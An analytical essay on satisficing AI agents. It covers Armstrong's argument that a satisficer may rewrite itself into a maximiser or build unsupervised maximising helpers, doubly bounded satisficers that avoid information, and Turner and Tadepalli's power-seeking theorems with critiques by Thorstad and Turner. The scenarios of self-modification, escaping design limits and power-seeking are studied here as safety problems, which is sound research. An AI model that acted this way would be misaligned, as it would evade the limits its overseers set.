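An ethical theory, on the other hand, does not have to narrow the permissible acts to one. The nurse may go to bed or return to work, and satisficing consequentialists wanted their theory to leave her that freedom. She can then decide by how tired she is or how much she likes the patients. Chappell even holds that in one sense of "ought" she ought to do what is best, while permissibility concerns only what she could do without deserving blame. An artificial agent with a list of permissible plans still has to carry out one of them, and it has no tiredness or fondness to decide by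 unless its designers supply something similar.

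## Satisficers that rewrite themselves or build other agents

A satisficer's threshold permits plans that remove the threshold. The agent may rewrite itself as a maximiser or, if it can't edit its own program, build a maximiser to do the work. In 2015 Armstrong listed this among many odd things a satisficer could do. In 2011 he had made the stronger claim that a satisficer would want to do it.

### Permission and preference

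The argument in *Satisficers want to become maximisers* starts from an inequality. If U is the satisficer's utility function, then

E[U, given an agent that maximises U] ≥ E[U, given an agent that satisfices U].

The two agents are otherwise alike, but the maximiser takes the option with the highest expected utility at every decision, while the satisficer sometimes takes a lower one, so the maximiser can't do worse on average. A satisficer that has found a strategy S that would reach its threshold could therefore turn itself into a maximiser instead, which would then carry out S or something better. This is the easier route if S is complicated and rewriting itself is simple, as Armstrong expected for an agent that improves its own program. He concluded that people should assume satisficers are as likely to be dangerous as maximisers, unless programmers banned this manoeuvre exceedingly well.

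Some readers doubted the inequality. One pointed out that a satisficer can avoid risks that a maximiser would take, such as buying lottery tickets whose average payout exceeds their price. Armstrong replied that this caution makes it worse at maximising expected utility. That is correct, although the cautious agent may end up with more in almost every case. Another reader thought that a satisficer would make modest demands, because trying to take over the world would provoke opposition. But a maximiser can foresee opposition too, and it will also make modest demands when they have the higher expected utility. The inequality does fail, as Armstrong acknowledged, if other agents punish maximisers for being maximisers, however they behave.

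The weaker part of the argument is the step from "this would meet the threshold" to "this is what the agent will do". Armstrong's later post *Agents that don't become maximisers* (2017) shows how much the inequality supports. Let g be 1 for a plan whose expected utility reaches the threshold and 0 for any other plan. If a maximiser picks plan p over plan q, then E[U | p] > E[U | q]. Because g never falls as expected utility rises, it follows that

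g(E[U | p]) ≥ g(E[U | q]),

so a satisficer may pick p as well. Every choice a maximiser makes is therefore open to a satisficer, but the reverse doesn't hold.

This permits a satisficer to become a maximiser, but the satisficer prefers to do so only if it has a rule that favours low effort and rewriting itself takes less effort than the alternatives. In the six-plan example, the satisficer using the least-effort rule chose Delegate because it took the least effort. A satisficer that takes the first acceptable plan it finds has no such preference, and it presses the button if it thinks of that first.

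A reader of the 2011 post asked why a satisficer with high enough expectations wouldn't be content to stay as it was. Armstrong answered that becoming a maximiser would meet the requirement, whereas staying a satisficer might not, since an agent content merely to remain a satisficer would never get anything done. This answer compares becoming a maximiser with having no plan. It should compare it with staying a satisficer and carrying out S, which also meets the requirement. Someone else suggested that the satisficer would often find itself below the threshold, and was told that it could then make the same decisions as a maximiser without rewriting itself.

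### Sally and the second showcase

A reader called BruceyB found a case in which that answer fails. Sally the Satisficer, whose threshold is nine expected paperclips, plays a game show that begins with a fair coin toss. If she loses, she gets eight paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her nine, and if she turns those down, she gets ten.

| Sally's response to the offer of nine | If she loses the toss | If she wins the toss | Expected paperclips |
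|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts | 8 | 9 | (8 + 9)/2 = 8.5 |
| Refuses | 8 | 10 | (8 + 10)/2 = 9 |

Before the toss, Sally knows that a satisficer offered nine paperclips will accept them, because nine meets her threshold. If she stays a satisficer, she can expect only 8.5, which is below the threshold. A maximiser would hold out for ten, so becoming one raises her expectation to 9. She therefore has to change to meet her threshold.

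The example relies on an unstated tie-breaking rule. When the host makes the offer, refusing it also meets her threshold, since it leads to ten paperclips, so an expected-utility satisficer could do either. But she doesn't have to accept every time for the example to work. If she would accept with probability p, her expectation before the toss is 9 − p/2, which is below 9 unless p is zero, so any doubt about whether she will refuse is enough to make her change.

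Sally could bring her expectation to 9 by becoming a maximiser, by raising her threshold to ten, or by adding a single instruction to refuse the first offer. Armstrong therefore goes too far when he says, in a note added to his post, that she would find rewriting herself as a maximiser "to be the only good strategy". The example proves only that a satisficer sometimes has to alter itself.

### Choosing the whole strategy in advance

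Sally runs into trouble because she judges each move when she comes to it. If she compared whole strategies before the toss, only the one that refuses the offer would pass. If she then kept to it, she wouldn't need to rewrite herself. Readers of the 2011 post connected this with updateless decision theory, in which an agent asks what it would have wanted to commit to before it learned its situation.

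Maximisers that decide move by move can have the same difficulty. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) describes a standard puzzle in which a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks you for $10. If it lands tails, the predictor gives you $100, but only if you would have paid after heads. Once the coin has landed heads, paying only loses you $10, and under the two most popular decision theories, you should refuse. Before the toss, though, being someone who would pay is worth (−10 + 100)/2 = $45 on average. A maximiser that expects to refuse therefore has a reason to rewrite itself before the toss.

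Demski and colleagues prove that a maximiser which chooses its entire policy at once never strictly prefers to modify itself. They pair each policy that involves self-modification with one that produces the same outward behaviour without changing the program. Because they assume that success depends only on behaviour, the two policies have the same expected utility. This assumption excludes agents that punish maximisers for being maximisers.

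The theorem concerns maximisers, but the pairing also works for satisficers. If becoming a maximiser would reach the threshold, then so would taking the same actions without becoming one. Under the same assumption, a satisficer that chooses whole policies never has to rewrite itself, but it still may, because both policies reach the threshold.

Armstrong concluded instead from Sally's case that a satisficer choosing whole strategies would already behave like a maximiser. A reader replied that it would be closer to an ordinary satisficer, because it could still use its tie-breaking rule whenever several strategies met its threshold. For example, if Sally got ten paperclips instead of eight for losing the toss, her expectation would be 9.5 if she accepted the nine and 10 if she refused them. Both strategies would meet her threshold, so she could accept.

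Demski and colleagues are dissatisfied with the theorem because a powerful agent can't feasibly work out its response to every situation in one computation. It has to do some of its thinking when the situation arises, and an earlier version of the agent can't predict all of that thinking. Armstrong noted that a satisficer that isn't sure it can work out all the right strategies beforehand might become a maximiser as a precaution. Demski and colleagues also prove results for agents that choose one response at a time, but those results need stronger assumptions, including that the agent's separate choices don't work against each other.

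### Leaving the work to another machine

Forbidding a satisficer to edit its own program wouldn't solve the problem, since it could build a maximiser instead. One commenter under the 2011 post thought this was the real danger, because building a helper that gathers resources is often a simple and effective way to reach a threshold. The helper may then carry on unsupervised after the satisficer has reached its threshold. Another commenter pointed out that the helper needn't be a maximiser, since a machine that makes paperclips and copies of itself could be extremely dangerous without comparing any plans.

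A designer could forbid the agent to build optimisers, but would then have to define "optimiser". According to *Mild optimization*, even a thermostat forces part of its surroundings towards a chosen temperature. Many devices between a thermostat and a second AI also push the world towards some result, and a satisficer could reach its threshold by building any of them. The effort needed to build a device doesn't show whether it is safe. *Mild optimization* compares the agent with a very intelligent person who grows lazy and builds an AI because that takes only a limited amount of work.

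The page itself suggests counting the optimising power of anything an agent creates as part of the agent's own. A mild agent could then build an equally mild agent, but not a ruthless one. Applying this rule would require a measure of optimising power that covers processes that arise inside the agent as well as the machines it builds.

### What other definitions do to the argument

Armstrong's satisficer has a threshold for its expected utility. Other kinds of satisficer in the discussion would respond differently to the chance of becoming a maximiser, and some of the readers who disagreed under his post had a different kind in mind.

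The critic who wanted satisfaction inside the utility function proposed an agent whose score is its expected number of paperclips, capped at nine. He said it would be indifferent between remaining a satisficer and becoming a maximiser. That is true if it would expect at least nine paperclips either way. But in Sally's position it would score 8.5 by staying as it was and 9 by changing, so it would change. If the cap applied to each outcome instead of the average, ten paperclips would be worth no more to Sally than nine. Her expected score would be 8.5 whether she accepted or refused, so she would have no reason to change.

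An agent that caps the utility of each outcome may even refuse to hand over to an ordinary maximiser. If the prize in Lottery were 10¹³⁰ paperclips, still with a probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰, Lottery's expected value would be 10³⁰ paperclips, far more than Delegate's. A maximiser would therefore take the gamble and almost certainly make nothing, so the capped agent would do much better to press the button itself. But keeping control doesn't make the capped agent mild, because it already maximises its capped utility.

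A penalty for overshooting gives an agent a stronger reason not to build a maximiser. The critic's other agent, whose goal is an expected number of paperclips between 8 and 11, would lose its whole score by building a maximiser that is likely to make 10¹². It could still build an agent that maximises the chance of having exactly ten, because Inspect has an expected value of 9.99, which is within that range. If the penalty applies to the actual number of paperclips, the agent is a maximiser from the start, like Bostrom's AI whose goal was exactly one million.

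The button shows why a duty never to fall below the threshold again could lead an agent to blind itself or switch itself off. After pressing the button, the agent expects 9 paperclips. If it looks at the tray, its estimate has a 90% chance of rising to 10 and a 10% chance of falling to 0. Looking doesn't change the estimate on average, but it risks breaking the duty, and the agent can avoid that risk by not looking. The duty also gives the agent a reason not to become a maximiser, since a maximiser would look, but an agent that avoids finding out whether it has failed isn't very useful.

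### Consistency and stability

In *Reflective stability*, Eliezer Yudkowsky calls an agent reflectively consistent if it would approve a successor of its own kind, and reflectively stable if it would approve only successors of its own kind. The successor may be a new machine or a rewritten version of the agent. Yudkowsky classes the expected-utility satisficer as consistent but not stable, because it will approve another satisficer but may also approve a maximiser.

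A paperclip maximiser has a stable goal, because a successor with a different goal would normally make fewer paperclips. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) proves a similar result, that an agent will not change its utility function if it maximises expected utility, foresees the effects of modifying itself and judges the future by its current utility function. The proof assumes that the agent knows which actions would modify it, because otherwise it might change itself by accident.

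Stability matters for satisficers because their supposed safety depends on their remaining satisficers. If designers have shown that an agent is safe assuming it uses a threshold, their work may not apply to the agent it turns into. Stability is not good in itself, since a paperclip maximiser can be stable and still dangerous.

Armstrong disagrees with part of this classification. In *Not all non-maximisers become maximisers* (2017), he writes that satisficers aren't even reflectively consistent, because in some situations they prefer to become maximisers. Both descriptions can be right, but in different situations. A satisficer can approve a satisficing successor that would reach the threshold. Sally can't approve a successor that would behave as she does, because its expectation would be 8.5, which is below her threshold. So Yudkowsky's verdict holds only if another satisficer would do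 well enough.

### The search for an alternative

Yudkowsky wanted a rule of choice that an agent with limited computing power could follow and would keep if it could rewrite itself. The page *Other-izing* on Arbital, a website of technical explanations, calls finding such a rule the open "other-izer" problem and argues against three existing rules.

An agent with limited computing power can't be a true maximiser, because it can't calculate the expected utility of every possible action. Satisficing is more realistic, but it lacks stability and can be wasteful. For example, if the threshold is 0.95 and the agent has a policy worth 0.98, it could follow a policy worth 0 instead 3% of the time and still pass, since 0.98 × 0.97 = 0.9506. Yudkowsky thought people would be disturbed to see an otherwise trustworthy AI do this.

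The third rule is meliorising, which means keeping the current policy until the agent finds a better one. A meliorising agent that has settled on Button won't switch to Button-plus, because the two have the same expected utility, whereas a satisficer could take either. But the meliorising agent will switch to Inspect or Delegate if it finds either plan. It can approve a successor that meliorises, but it can also approve a maximiser if it expects the maximiser to do better.

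A solution should at least be reflectively consistent and preferably stable, and it should be acceptable in an AI that people use for limited tasks. Yudkowsky also wanted an adjustable setting for how hard the agent optimises, which would have to survive when the agent rewrote itself. *Mild optimization* mentions possible progress in the quantiliser, which picks at random from the best fraction of a trusted source's likely actions. In 2025, Demski and colleagues called their mathematical results on agents that preserve their own properties sketches, and said that such theorems had a long way to go before they could offer significant practical advice.

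### A satisficer with two limits

Armstrong's 2017 posts explore an agent that avoids becoming a maximiser of its own utility function. His doubly bounded satisficer has a lower limit q and an upper limit r, and tries to keep its expected utility between them:

q ≤ E[U] ≤ r.

The argument from the inequality fails once there is an upper limit, because a rise in expected utility can take a plan out of the acceptable range. The agent may then have to reject a choice that a maximiser would make.

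In one of Armstrong's examples, the agent sees two random numbers between 0 and 1 and receives whichever it chooses as its utility. Always choosing the larger gives an expected utility of 2/3, and choosing at random gives 1/2. If the agent's expected utility must stay between limits just below and just above 1/2, it may choose at random but may not always take the larger. If the limits are just below and just above 2/3, it has to behave almost exactly like a maximiser, because no policy can do better than 2/3. A designer who wanted to exclude maximising would therefore need to know what a maximiser could achieve.

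In a second, stranger example, three actions yield utilities of 0, 5 and 10, and the agent wants an expected utility between 4 and 6. One action is removed at random, with equal probability, and the agent must choose between the other two. If it decides in advance which action to take from each pair, without randomizing, it has eight possible policies, and only two of them meet the target. One takes 0 over 5, 5 over 10, and 10 over 0, for an average of (0 + 5 + 10)/3 = 5. The other reverses all three choices and has the same average. Both policies are cyclic, so no ranking of the three actions fits them. The other six each fit a ranking, but their averages all lie outside the target range.

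The agent can avoid the circle if it may randomise. It can wait to see which pair remains, take 5 whenever it is available, and otherwise toss a coin between 0 and 10. But this depends on the utilities. If they were 0, 4 and 11, an agent left with 0 and 4 could not get its expectation above 4. The agent would therefore have reason to commit in advance to one of the circular policies, which still average 5.

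The agent may also avoid information. Armstrong gave the example of an agent that wants its belief in some claim to stay between 0.4 and 0.6, and that could settle the matter by watching a videotape. If its belief is already in that range, it is better off not watching. If its belief is 0.3, evidence can't raise it on average, but the agent can choose which kind of evidence to get. Armstrong suggested having an idiot watch the tape and describe it vaguely. The description might leave the agent with a belief of 0.5 one time in five and 0.25 the rest of the time. The average is still 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.3, but the agent has a 20% chance of landing in the range, whereas watching the tape would have left it certain either way and therefore outside the range.

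The upper limit improves safety less than one might hope. Suppose utility runs from 0 to 1 and the agent wants an expected utility between 0.8 and 1. It may follow an extreme policy with a 90% chance of utility 1 and a 10% chance of utility 0, since its expected utility is 0.9. Armstrong conceded that such an agent can choose a maximising policy and mix it with deliberate inefficiency, so "it isn't really any better" than an ordinary satisficer.

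The agent also does not reliably keep its original design. If it knows exactly what every policy will lead to, it can turn itself into a maximiser of a different function, one that equals 1 when U is between the limits and 0 otherwise. Under uncertainty that replacement may no longer work, but Armstrong still called the design highly unstable and expected that it would usually modify itself into something else very quickly.

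## Choosing at random among good-enough plans

Armstrong's upper limit changes which plans are acceptable, but the agent still has to choose among them. The tie-breaking rule that looks most neutral is to pick one at random, with equal probability. The designer then doesn't need a measure of effort or harm, or any ranking of the plans. The rule also specifies how likely the agent is to choose each plan, which a threshold alone doesn't do.

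Five of the six paperclip plans reach the threshold of 9, so an agent that follows this rule picks Button one time in five. It picks a harmful plan (Inspect, Delegate or Button-plus) three times in five, and Lottery one time in five.

The agent is less likely to pick Button if there are additional harmful ways to press the button. With n further variants of Button-plus, each with a different needless harm, there are 5 + n acceptable plans, and the agent picks Button with probability 1/(5 + n). With 95 further variants, it picks Button one time in a hundred.

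Such variants multiply quickly when an agent can combine them. Suppose it could do any combination of ten harmful things while pressing the button. There are then 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways to press the button, and only one of them does no needless harm. Harmless extras, such as humming a tune, don't improve the odds of choosing a harmless plan. The agent can hum during a harmful plan too, so each extra doubles the number of both harmful and harmless plans.

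### What counts as one plan

These figures depend on how one divides the agent's behaviour into plans. If pressing the button with the left hand and pressing it with the right are separate plans, the original example has six acceptable plans, two of them harmless. If all versions that do needless harm count as one plan, "press the button and do some harm", the chance of picking Button goes back to one in five, however many kinds of harm there are.

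Both ways of counting are legitimate. One could also list every possible sequence of movements, but that list would be enormous, and it is hard to guess what share would be harmless. If a plan can include any whole number, such as how many letters to send, there may be infinitely many acceptable plans. In that case they cannot all be equally likely, because equal positive probabilities would add up to more than 1 and probabilities of zero would add up to 0. "Choose at random" is therefore as ambiguous as "do the minimum" until someone specifies the list of plans.

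Alexander Turner, then at Oregon State University, used random choice to define a satisficer in 2021. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, give the definition as a formula. Let C be a finite set of options, X a part of that set, and t the threshold. Then

P(the agent picks from X) = (number of options in X with expected utility ≥ t) / (number of options in C with expected utility ≥ t).

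If nothing in C reaches the threshold, they set the result to 0 for every option, which leaves open what the agent does.

In this definition, an option is a list of probabilities for the possible outcomes, so two ways of acting that lead to the same outcomes with the same probabilities are one option. How often the agent picks each option therefore depends on how much detail the outcomes include. If they include only the number of paperclips, Button and Button-plus are the same option, a 90% chance of ten and a 10% chance of none. The agent then has four acceptable options instead of five and picks this one a quarter of the time, but the definition doesn't determine whether it also makes the irreversible change. If the outcomes also include changes to the world, Button and Button-plus are separate options, and the agent picks each a fifth of the time.

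### Six assignments of the same utilities

Turner was more interested in what happens across many utility functions than in any single one. He and Tadepalli illustrate this with the video game Pac-Man, whose hero eats pellets in a maze while avoiding ghosts. They simplify the game to three outcomes, in which Pac-Man dies immediately, survives and ends up with a cherry, or survives and ends up with an apple.

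Suppose the three outcomes have utilities of 10, 5 and 0 in some order, and the threshold is 3. There are six ways to assign the utilities:

| Death | Cherry | Apple | Acceptable outcomes | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | death, cherry | 1/2 |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | death, apple | 1/2 |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | death, cherry | 1/2 |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | death, apple | 1/2 |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | cherry, apple | 1 |
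| 0 | 5 | 10 | cherry, apple | 1 |

Survival is certain in two of the six assignments and as likely as death in the other four. A caption in the paper states that two thirds of assignments strictly favour survival under each of four decision rules, including satisficing. For satisficing, the share is actually one third.

A maximiser survives in four of the six assignments and dies in the two that give death the highest utility. The satisficer has the same average chance of survival, (4 × ½ + 2 × 1)/6 = 2/3, although it looks safer for Pac-Man because it never chooses certain death.

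The agreement arises because death, cherry and apple each receive every utility equally often across the six assignments. A rule that depends only on utilities, treats equal ones alike and always picks something must therefore choose each outcome a third of the time on average. Moving the threshold only changes how those choices are spread across the assignments. At a threshold of 7 the satisficer behaves exactly like the maximiser, and at 0 it accepts everything and survives with probability 2/3 in every assignment. On this measure, a modest threshold doesn't change how often the agent ends up in the larger group of outcomes.

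### The general theorem

Turner and Tadepalli call the set of all reassignments of the same utilities an orbit. The six rows of the table are one orbit. They call a way of making decisions retargetable from one group of outcomes, A, to another, B, if some reshuffling of the utilities turns every assignment under which A is more likely into one under which B is more likely.

Some procedures can be redirected in several ways. If n reshufflings all work, and never produce the same assignment twice, then in every orbit

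(number of assignments that favour B) ≥ n × (number of assignments that favour A).

The proof counts utility assignments, as the Pac-Man maximiser illustrates. Pac-Man dies when death, cherry and apple are worth 10, 5 and 0. He survives if we swap the utilities of death and cherry, giving 5, 10 and 0, or those of death and apple, giving 0, 5 and 10. The same swaps turn the other fatal assignment, 10, 0 and 5, into two more in which he survives. All four are different, so at least twice as many assignments lead to survival as to death.

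For the satisficer in the table, the inequality is 2 ≥ 2 × 0. This is true, but weaker than the phrase "tend to seek power" suggests. With a threshold of 11, no outcome would be acceptable, and the theorem would still hold because 0 ≥ 0.

The version for satisficers applies to finite sets of options and requires B to contain n copies of A. Swapping outcomes in pairs turns A into a copy. For example, swapping death with the cherry turns the option "certain death" into "certain cherry", and swapping death with the apple gives a second copy. Each swap must also leave the other copies and the full set of available options unchanged.

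Even if B has more options than A, the agent may choose from A under most assignments of utilities. Suppose A has one option, which leads to outcome 1 for certain. B has two gambles between outcomes 2 and 3, one with odds of 30 to 70 and the other with odds of 70 to 30. Two of the outcomes have a utility of 10, the other has a utility of 0, and the threshold is 8. If outcome 1 has a utility of 0, both gambles are worth 10 and the agent takes one of them. If outcome 2 or outcome 3 has a utility of 0, the certain option is worth 10 and the gambles are worth only 3 and 7. The agent therefore takes the certain option in two of the three cases.

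The theorem does apply to Button and Button-plus if each plan has its own outcomes, so that a failed press with the irreversible change differs from a failed press without it. Both plans succeed nine times in ten, so exchanging their outcomes turns one plan into the other and leaves the other four plans unchanged. Every further variant with the same odds adds another copy of Button. Delegate isn't a copy, because it succeeds 99 times in 100.

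Turner and Tadepalli prove a similar result for any procedure whose choices depend only on the expected utilities of the available options. Besides satisficers, this includes maximisers, agents that seek the lowest expected utility, agents that draw a few options at random and take the best, and quantilisers that start from a uniform distribution over the options. Mixing these rules doesn't remove the tendency, so an agent that tosses a coin to decide whether to maximise or satisfice has it too.

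### Random outcomes and random actions

Turner's satisficer picks an outcome at random from those that are good enough, then does whatever is needed to bring it about. A machine that picks its actions at random usually gets nowhere. Pac-Man, for example, soon dies if someone presses the keys at random. This doesn't count against these results, because the satisficer chooses its actions to reach the outcome it picked. Turner and Tadepalli compare this to the difference between driving to a randomly chosen destination and turning the steering wheel randomly.

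Choosing a destination at random can lead to very different behavior from choosing each action at random. Suppose that getting out of a building takes ten correct left or right turns in a row, and that one mistake leads to a dead end. There is one destination inside the building and 99 outside. An agent that turns at random gets out one time in 1,024. An agent that can find its way and picks its destination at random leaves 99 times in 100, because all the outside destinations require leaving the building first, even though they have nothing else in common.

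Turner and Tadepalli call an agent power-seeking when it moves to a position that gives it access to more outcomes, as it does by staying alive or getting out of the room. The theorem concerns power in this sense. The agent needn't want power for its own sake, and it may use its freedom for something trivial.

The result also depends on whether the utilities are for first moves or for later outcomes. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game that Turner and Tadepalli analyse, the player starts on a platform and can go up, down, left or right, or jump. Suppose every first move except going down the ladder is fatal. If the agent's utilities are for the first move, most reassignments favour one of the four fatal moves. If they are for where the player ends up much later, most reassignments favour the ladder, since only a living player can reach the other rooms.

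An agent also has to be capable enough to reach those rooms. DQN, an early algorithm for learning such games, never learned to leave the first room, so no change to its rewards could have sent it elsewhere. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better algorithms are generally easier to redirect because they can reach more outcomes. A random satisficer with few abilities would choose among the few plans it knows how to carry out, and it would have more plans to choose from as it became more capable.

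### What makes the procedure dangerous

Turner concluded in 2021 that the danger of agents with utility functions comes from how easily a change of utilities redirects them, rather than from maximising too hard, as people had thought. If one group of outcomes is safe and the agent can reach a thousand copies of it that are harmful, then each assignment of utilities that leads to the safe group corresponds to a thousand that don't. The ratio is the same when the agent chooses a good-enough outcome instead of the best one.

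Turner listed several ways to avoid this problem. One is to know enough about the utility function in advance to exclude the dangerous reassignments. In his contrived example, a green pixel appears whenever the agent seeks power, and the designers know that their utility function gives a score of zero whenever the pixel appears. He considered this approach risky because designers often don't know what an objective will lead to.

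Another is to use a procedure that is biased towards the smaller, safer group, whatever the utilities are. Turner's example is an AI that learns to imitate people and so rarely does anything they haven't shown it. The first-acceptable-plan rule can have such a bias too. If the Pac-Man satisficer always considers death first, it chooses death in the four assignments where death is worth 10 or 5, and survives in only two. An agent that considered shutting itself down first would have a similar bias towards shutdown. The theorem doesn't cover such an agent because its choice depends on the order in which it considers options as well as on their expected utilities. The theorem also doesn't cover the rule that minimises change to the world, since that rule uses a second number besides expected utility.

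Such a bias works only while the safe option is good enough, and for a paperclip maker shutdown never is.

Turner had less hope for the other ways out. The exact symmetries that the theorem requires will often be missing in the real world, but he doubted that a few irregularities would stop agents from trying to survive. Describing the world with a different mathematical model might make the proofs fail for technical reasons without making anything safer. Finally, people could study what a trained network has learned instead of having the AI act. He also noted that people may not want to remove the tendency to seek power completely, because some useful tasks require an agent to gain some power.

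### Whether the reassigned utilities are likely ones

The theorem counts every reassignment in an orbit equally. David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, doubts that such a count reveals much about the agents people will build. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), he asks whether theorems of this kind support the claim that many AI systems would seek enough power to disempower humanity permanently. He concentrates on an earlier theorem about optimal behaviour, which Turner published with other colleagues in 2021, but he thinks many of his remarks should apply to its successors.

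His simplest complaint is that the theorems don't show that an agent would take so much power that people lost theirs. An agent that keeps its options open has power in the sense of being able to achieve many things, but it may use that power to benefit humanity or to save the whales. Thorstad makes this complaint about Turner and Tadepalli by name in an earlier version of the argument, *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024). It applies fully to satisficers, because the Pac-Man result is only about survival and the theorem contains no measure of harm to anyone.

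Thorstad also proposes a simple way to reverse the count. He replaces the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that an agent can enter but never leave, where it might, for example, count sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains copies of everything the agent could do elsewhere, and the theorem then implies that most reassignments favour going there. A defender could accept this, but then the danger has an easy remedy. The defender could instead reply that a sophisticated agent would see that all the dream states are much alike, but then the number of states is a poor guide to behaviour, including in the original argument about shutdown.

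The first horn of this dilemma applies literally to a random satisficer. If designers add 95 harmless ways of pressing the button to the original list, 96 of its 100 acceptable plans are harmless. The agent draws from this list at random, so it will usually pick a harmless plan even if it values all 100 equally. This works better than letting the agent hum a tune, because the new plans can't be combined with harmful extras. But each added plan has to reach the threshold, so a harmless activity that makes no paperclips, such as counting sheep, doesn't qualify. The designers would also need to know how many harmful plans the agent could think of.

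Thorstad's most important objection is that an agent acts on the utilities it has, not on rearrangements of them. In his example, he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers would make him a robber, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have become one. Adding blackmail and murder to the list creates many more rearrangements that favour crime, but it doesn't make him any more likely to have become a criminal.

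Similarly, Pac-Man is certain to survive in two of the six assignments, but this doesn't mean there is a one-third chance that a designer would build such an agent. Designers choose utilities with some purpose in mind, and training may shape what an agent values. The 2024 version adds that we want to know what will happen given the choices designers are likely to make.

This objection counts against the theorem about orbits, but it doesn't affect the one-in-five chance of Button, because that figure doesn't depend on reassigning utilities. The utility function counts paperclips throughout, and the random draw is part of the agent's design. The harmful variants are acceptable because the utility function ignores the harm. Leaving a harm out of the utility function is a more ordinary mistake than swapping the values of help and robbery, and it is enough to mean that a random satisficer might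 choose any harmful variant on its list.

Thorstad grants that trained systems sometimes pursue the wrong goal, but thinks this is much less likely to become catastrophic in systems that understand morality. He asked OpenAI's language model GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours in order to cure cancer faster, and it refused, giving sensible moral reasons. This is some evidence that the model could recognise a terrible plan, but a conversation doesn't test which plan it would choose when acting on its own. If an agent picks at random from all plans above a threshold, such moral judgments can affect its choice only if they are included in its utility function or another part of its design.

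### Turner's later doubts

Turner himself came to think that people were drawing the wrong lessons from this kind of counting. The 2022 paper already warns that its results "do not *prove*" that people will build power-seeking AI, and that a trained agent may not pursue the reward used to adjust its network during training.

Turner went further in *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (2024), where he called himself "kind of an expert on irrelevant counting arguments" and cited both of his papers on power-seeking. He mainly criticized a different argument, that training will probably produce AI systems that secretly scheme against people because there are more possible schemers than honest systems. He thought that argument provided practically no evidence about ordinary language models, since training doesn't pick at random from all the systems that fit the data.

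His memo repeats an example in which a network trained on 992 of the 100 million possible four-digit addition problems learned to solve problems it had not seen. Someone who only counted functions would have expected it to fail, because almost every function that gets those 992 right gives wrong answers to nearly all the rest.

Some readers of *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* objected that defenders of the argument about schemers had never meant to count functions in this way. Others objected to Turner's claims about reward, citing game-playing programs that search through possible moves and, in their view, directly seek the highest reward. Turner disagreed with that description. But when a reader asked about training a powerful AI for a very long time to achieve outcomes in many kinds of situations, he agreed that this could be a very bad idea.

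His doubts about training matter for the satisficer result only if the satisficer is trained. A programmer who lists plans, computes their expected utilities and draws one at random from those above the threshold will get the probabilities in Turner's formula. Before applying the formula to a trained system, someone would have to show that the system chooses this way. It might have a threshold and still strongly favour plans like those in its training, in which case the number of other acceptable plans would be little help in predicting its choice.

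## Writing low impact into the definition

A random draw gives a harmful plan the same chance as a harmless one. Armstrong wanted a satisficer to reject harmful plans, so he had to describe how it should affect everything besides its goal. In *Defining a limited satisficer*, he dropped the fixed threshold and listed the features he expected a proper satisficer to have.

### Seven conditions

Let S(u) be the proposed satisficer, whose goal is u, and let M(v) be a maximiser of some other goal, v. Armstrong describes S(u) mostly from the outside, by asking what other agents would gain or lose from it. The conditions that mention v should hold for many different goals. He didn't match them one by one to the informal picture of a satisficer, but they correspond fairly well to its four promises:

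| Condition | Promise it captures |
|---|---|
| M(v) would gain little by changing S(u) into S(v), a satisficer with the goal v | It spends little effort, so redirecting it achieves little |
| M(v) would gain little by making a deal in which S(u) partly adopts v | It spends little effort, so it has little to offer |
| Learning whether S(u) exists would tell M(v) little about the future | It leaves the rest of the world alone |
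| The existence of S(u) makes little difference to the expected value of v | It leaves the rest of the world alone |
| S(u) would not effectively help M(u), a maximiser of its own goal | It stops when it has enough |
| S(u) would not effectively resist M(−u), which wants u as low as possible | It gives up if success would take great disruption |
| S(u) would not have a large impact for a small gain in u | It leaves the rest of the world alone, even if it could do slightly better |

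These conditions exclude several of the six paperclip plans. Delegate builds a maximiser of the agent's own goal, which is about the most effective help one could give it. Inspect raises the expected number of paperclips from 9 to 9.99 but changes the world twenty times as much as Button. But the plan Nothing meets all seven conditions, because none of them requires any paperclips to be made.

The condition about changing S(u) into S(v) is weaker than it looks. S(v) would also be a limited satisficer, so M(v) might gain little from the change even if S(v) ran on a very powerful machine. M(v) could gain far more by turning that machine into a second v-maximiser.

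One reader thought a satisficer would resist M(−u). An agent with a threshold is idle while it has enough paperclips, but if a minimiser starts destroying them, the agent will use everything it has to get back above the threshold. Armstrong replied that this was the behaviour he wanted to avoid. Since he also wanted the threshold to depend on how easy the goal is to achieve, S(u) would presumably lower its threshold when the minimiser appeared.

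Armstrong also suggested testing whether the agent would kill all humans if it were given imaginary destructive powers that took no effort to use. The test removes the usual reason for expecting a satisficer to have little impact, which is that disturbing the world takes effort.

### A designer, a verifier and a hidden goal

The list doesn't explain how to build such an agent. Armstrong (2015), in *Creating a satisficer*, proposed a way to get one from two maximisers that disagree about v:

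1. People choose a goal u with an upper limit that is easy to approach. In Armstrong's example, u is 1 if the agent makes at least one paperclip and 0 otherwise, and the agent could easily make ten.
2. A designer, M(u − v), wants u high and v low. It doesn't know what u and v are, only that u's limit is easy to approach. It can affect the world only by proposing a design for a satisficer.
3. A verifier, M(εu + v), wants v high and cares very slightly about u, since ε is a small positive number. It knows v, sees all the designer's reasoning, and can veto the design. It decides as if people were going to release it later to pursue v itself.
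4. If the verifier accepts the design, people insert the goal u and run the result, S(u).

A reader of *Creating a satisficer* worked out what the two agents would accept. Let Δu and Δv be the changes in expected u and v that the satisficer would cause. The designer gains if Δu − Δv > 0, and the verifier gains if εΔu + Δv > 0. Together these give

−εΔu < Δv < Δu.

Within this range, the designer prefers the lowest Δv the verifier will accept, which is just above −εΔu and practically zero if ε is small.

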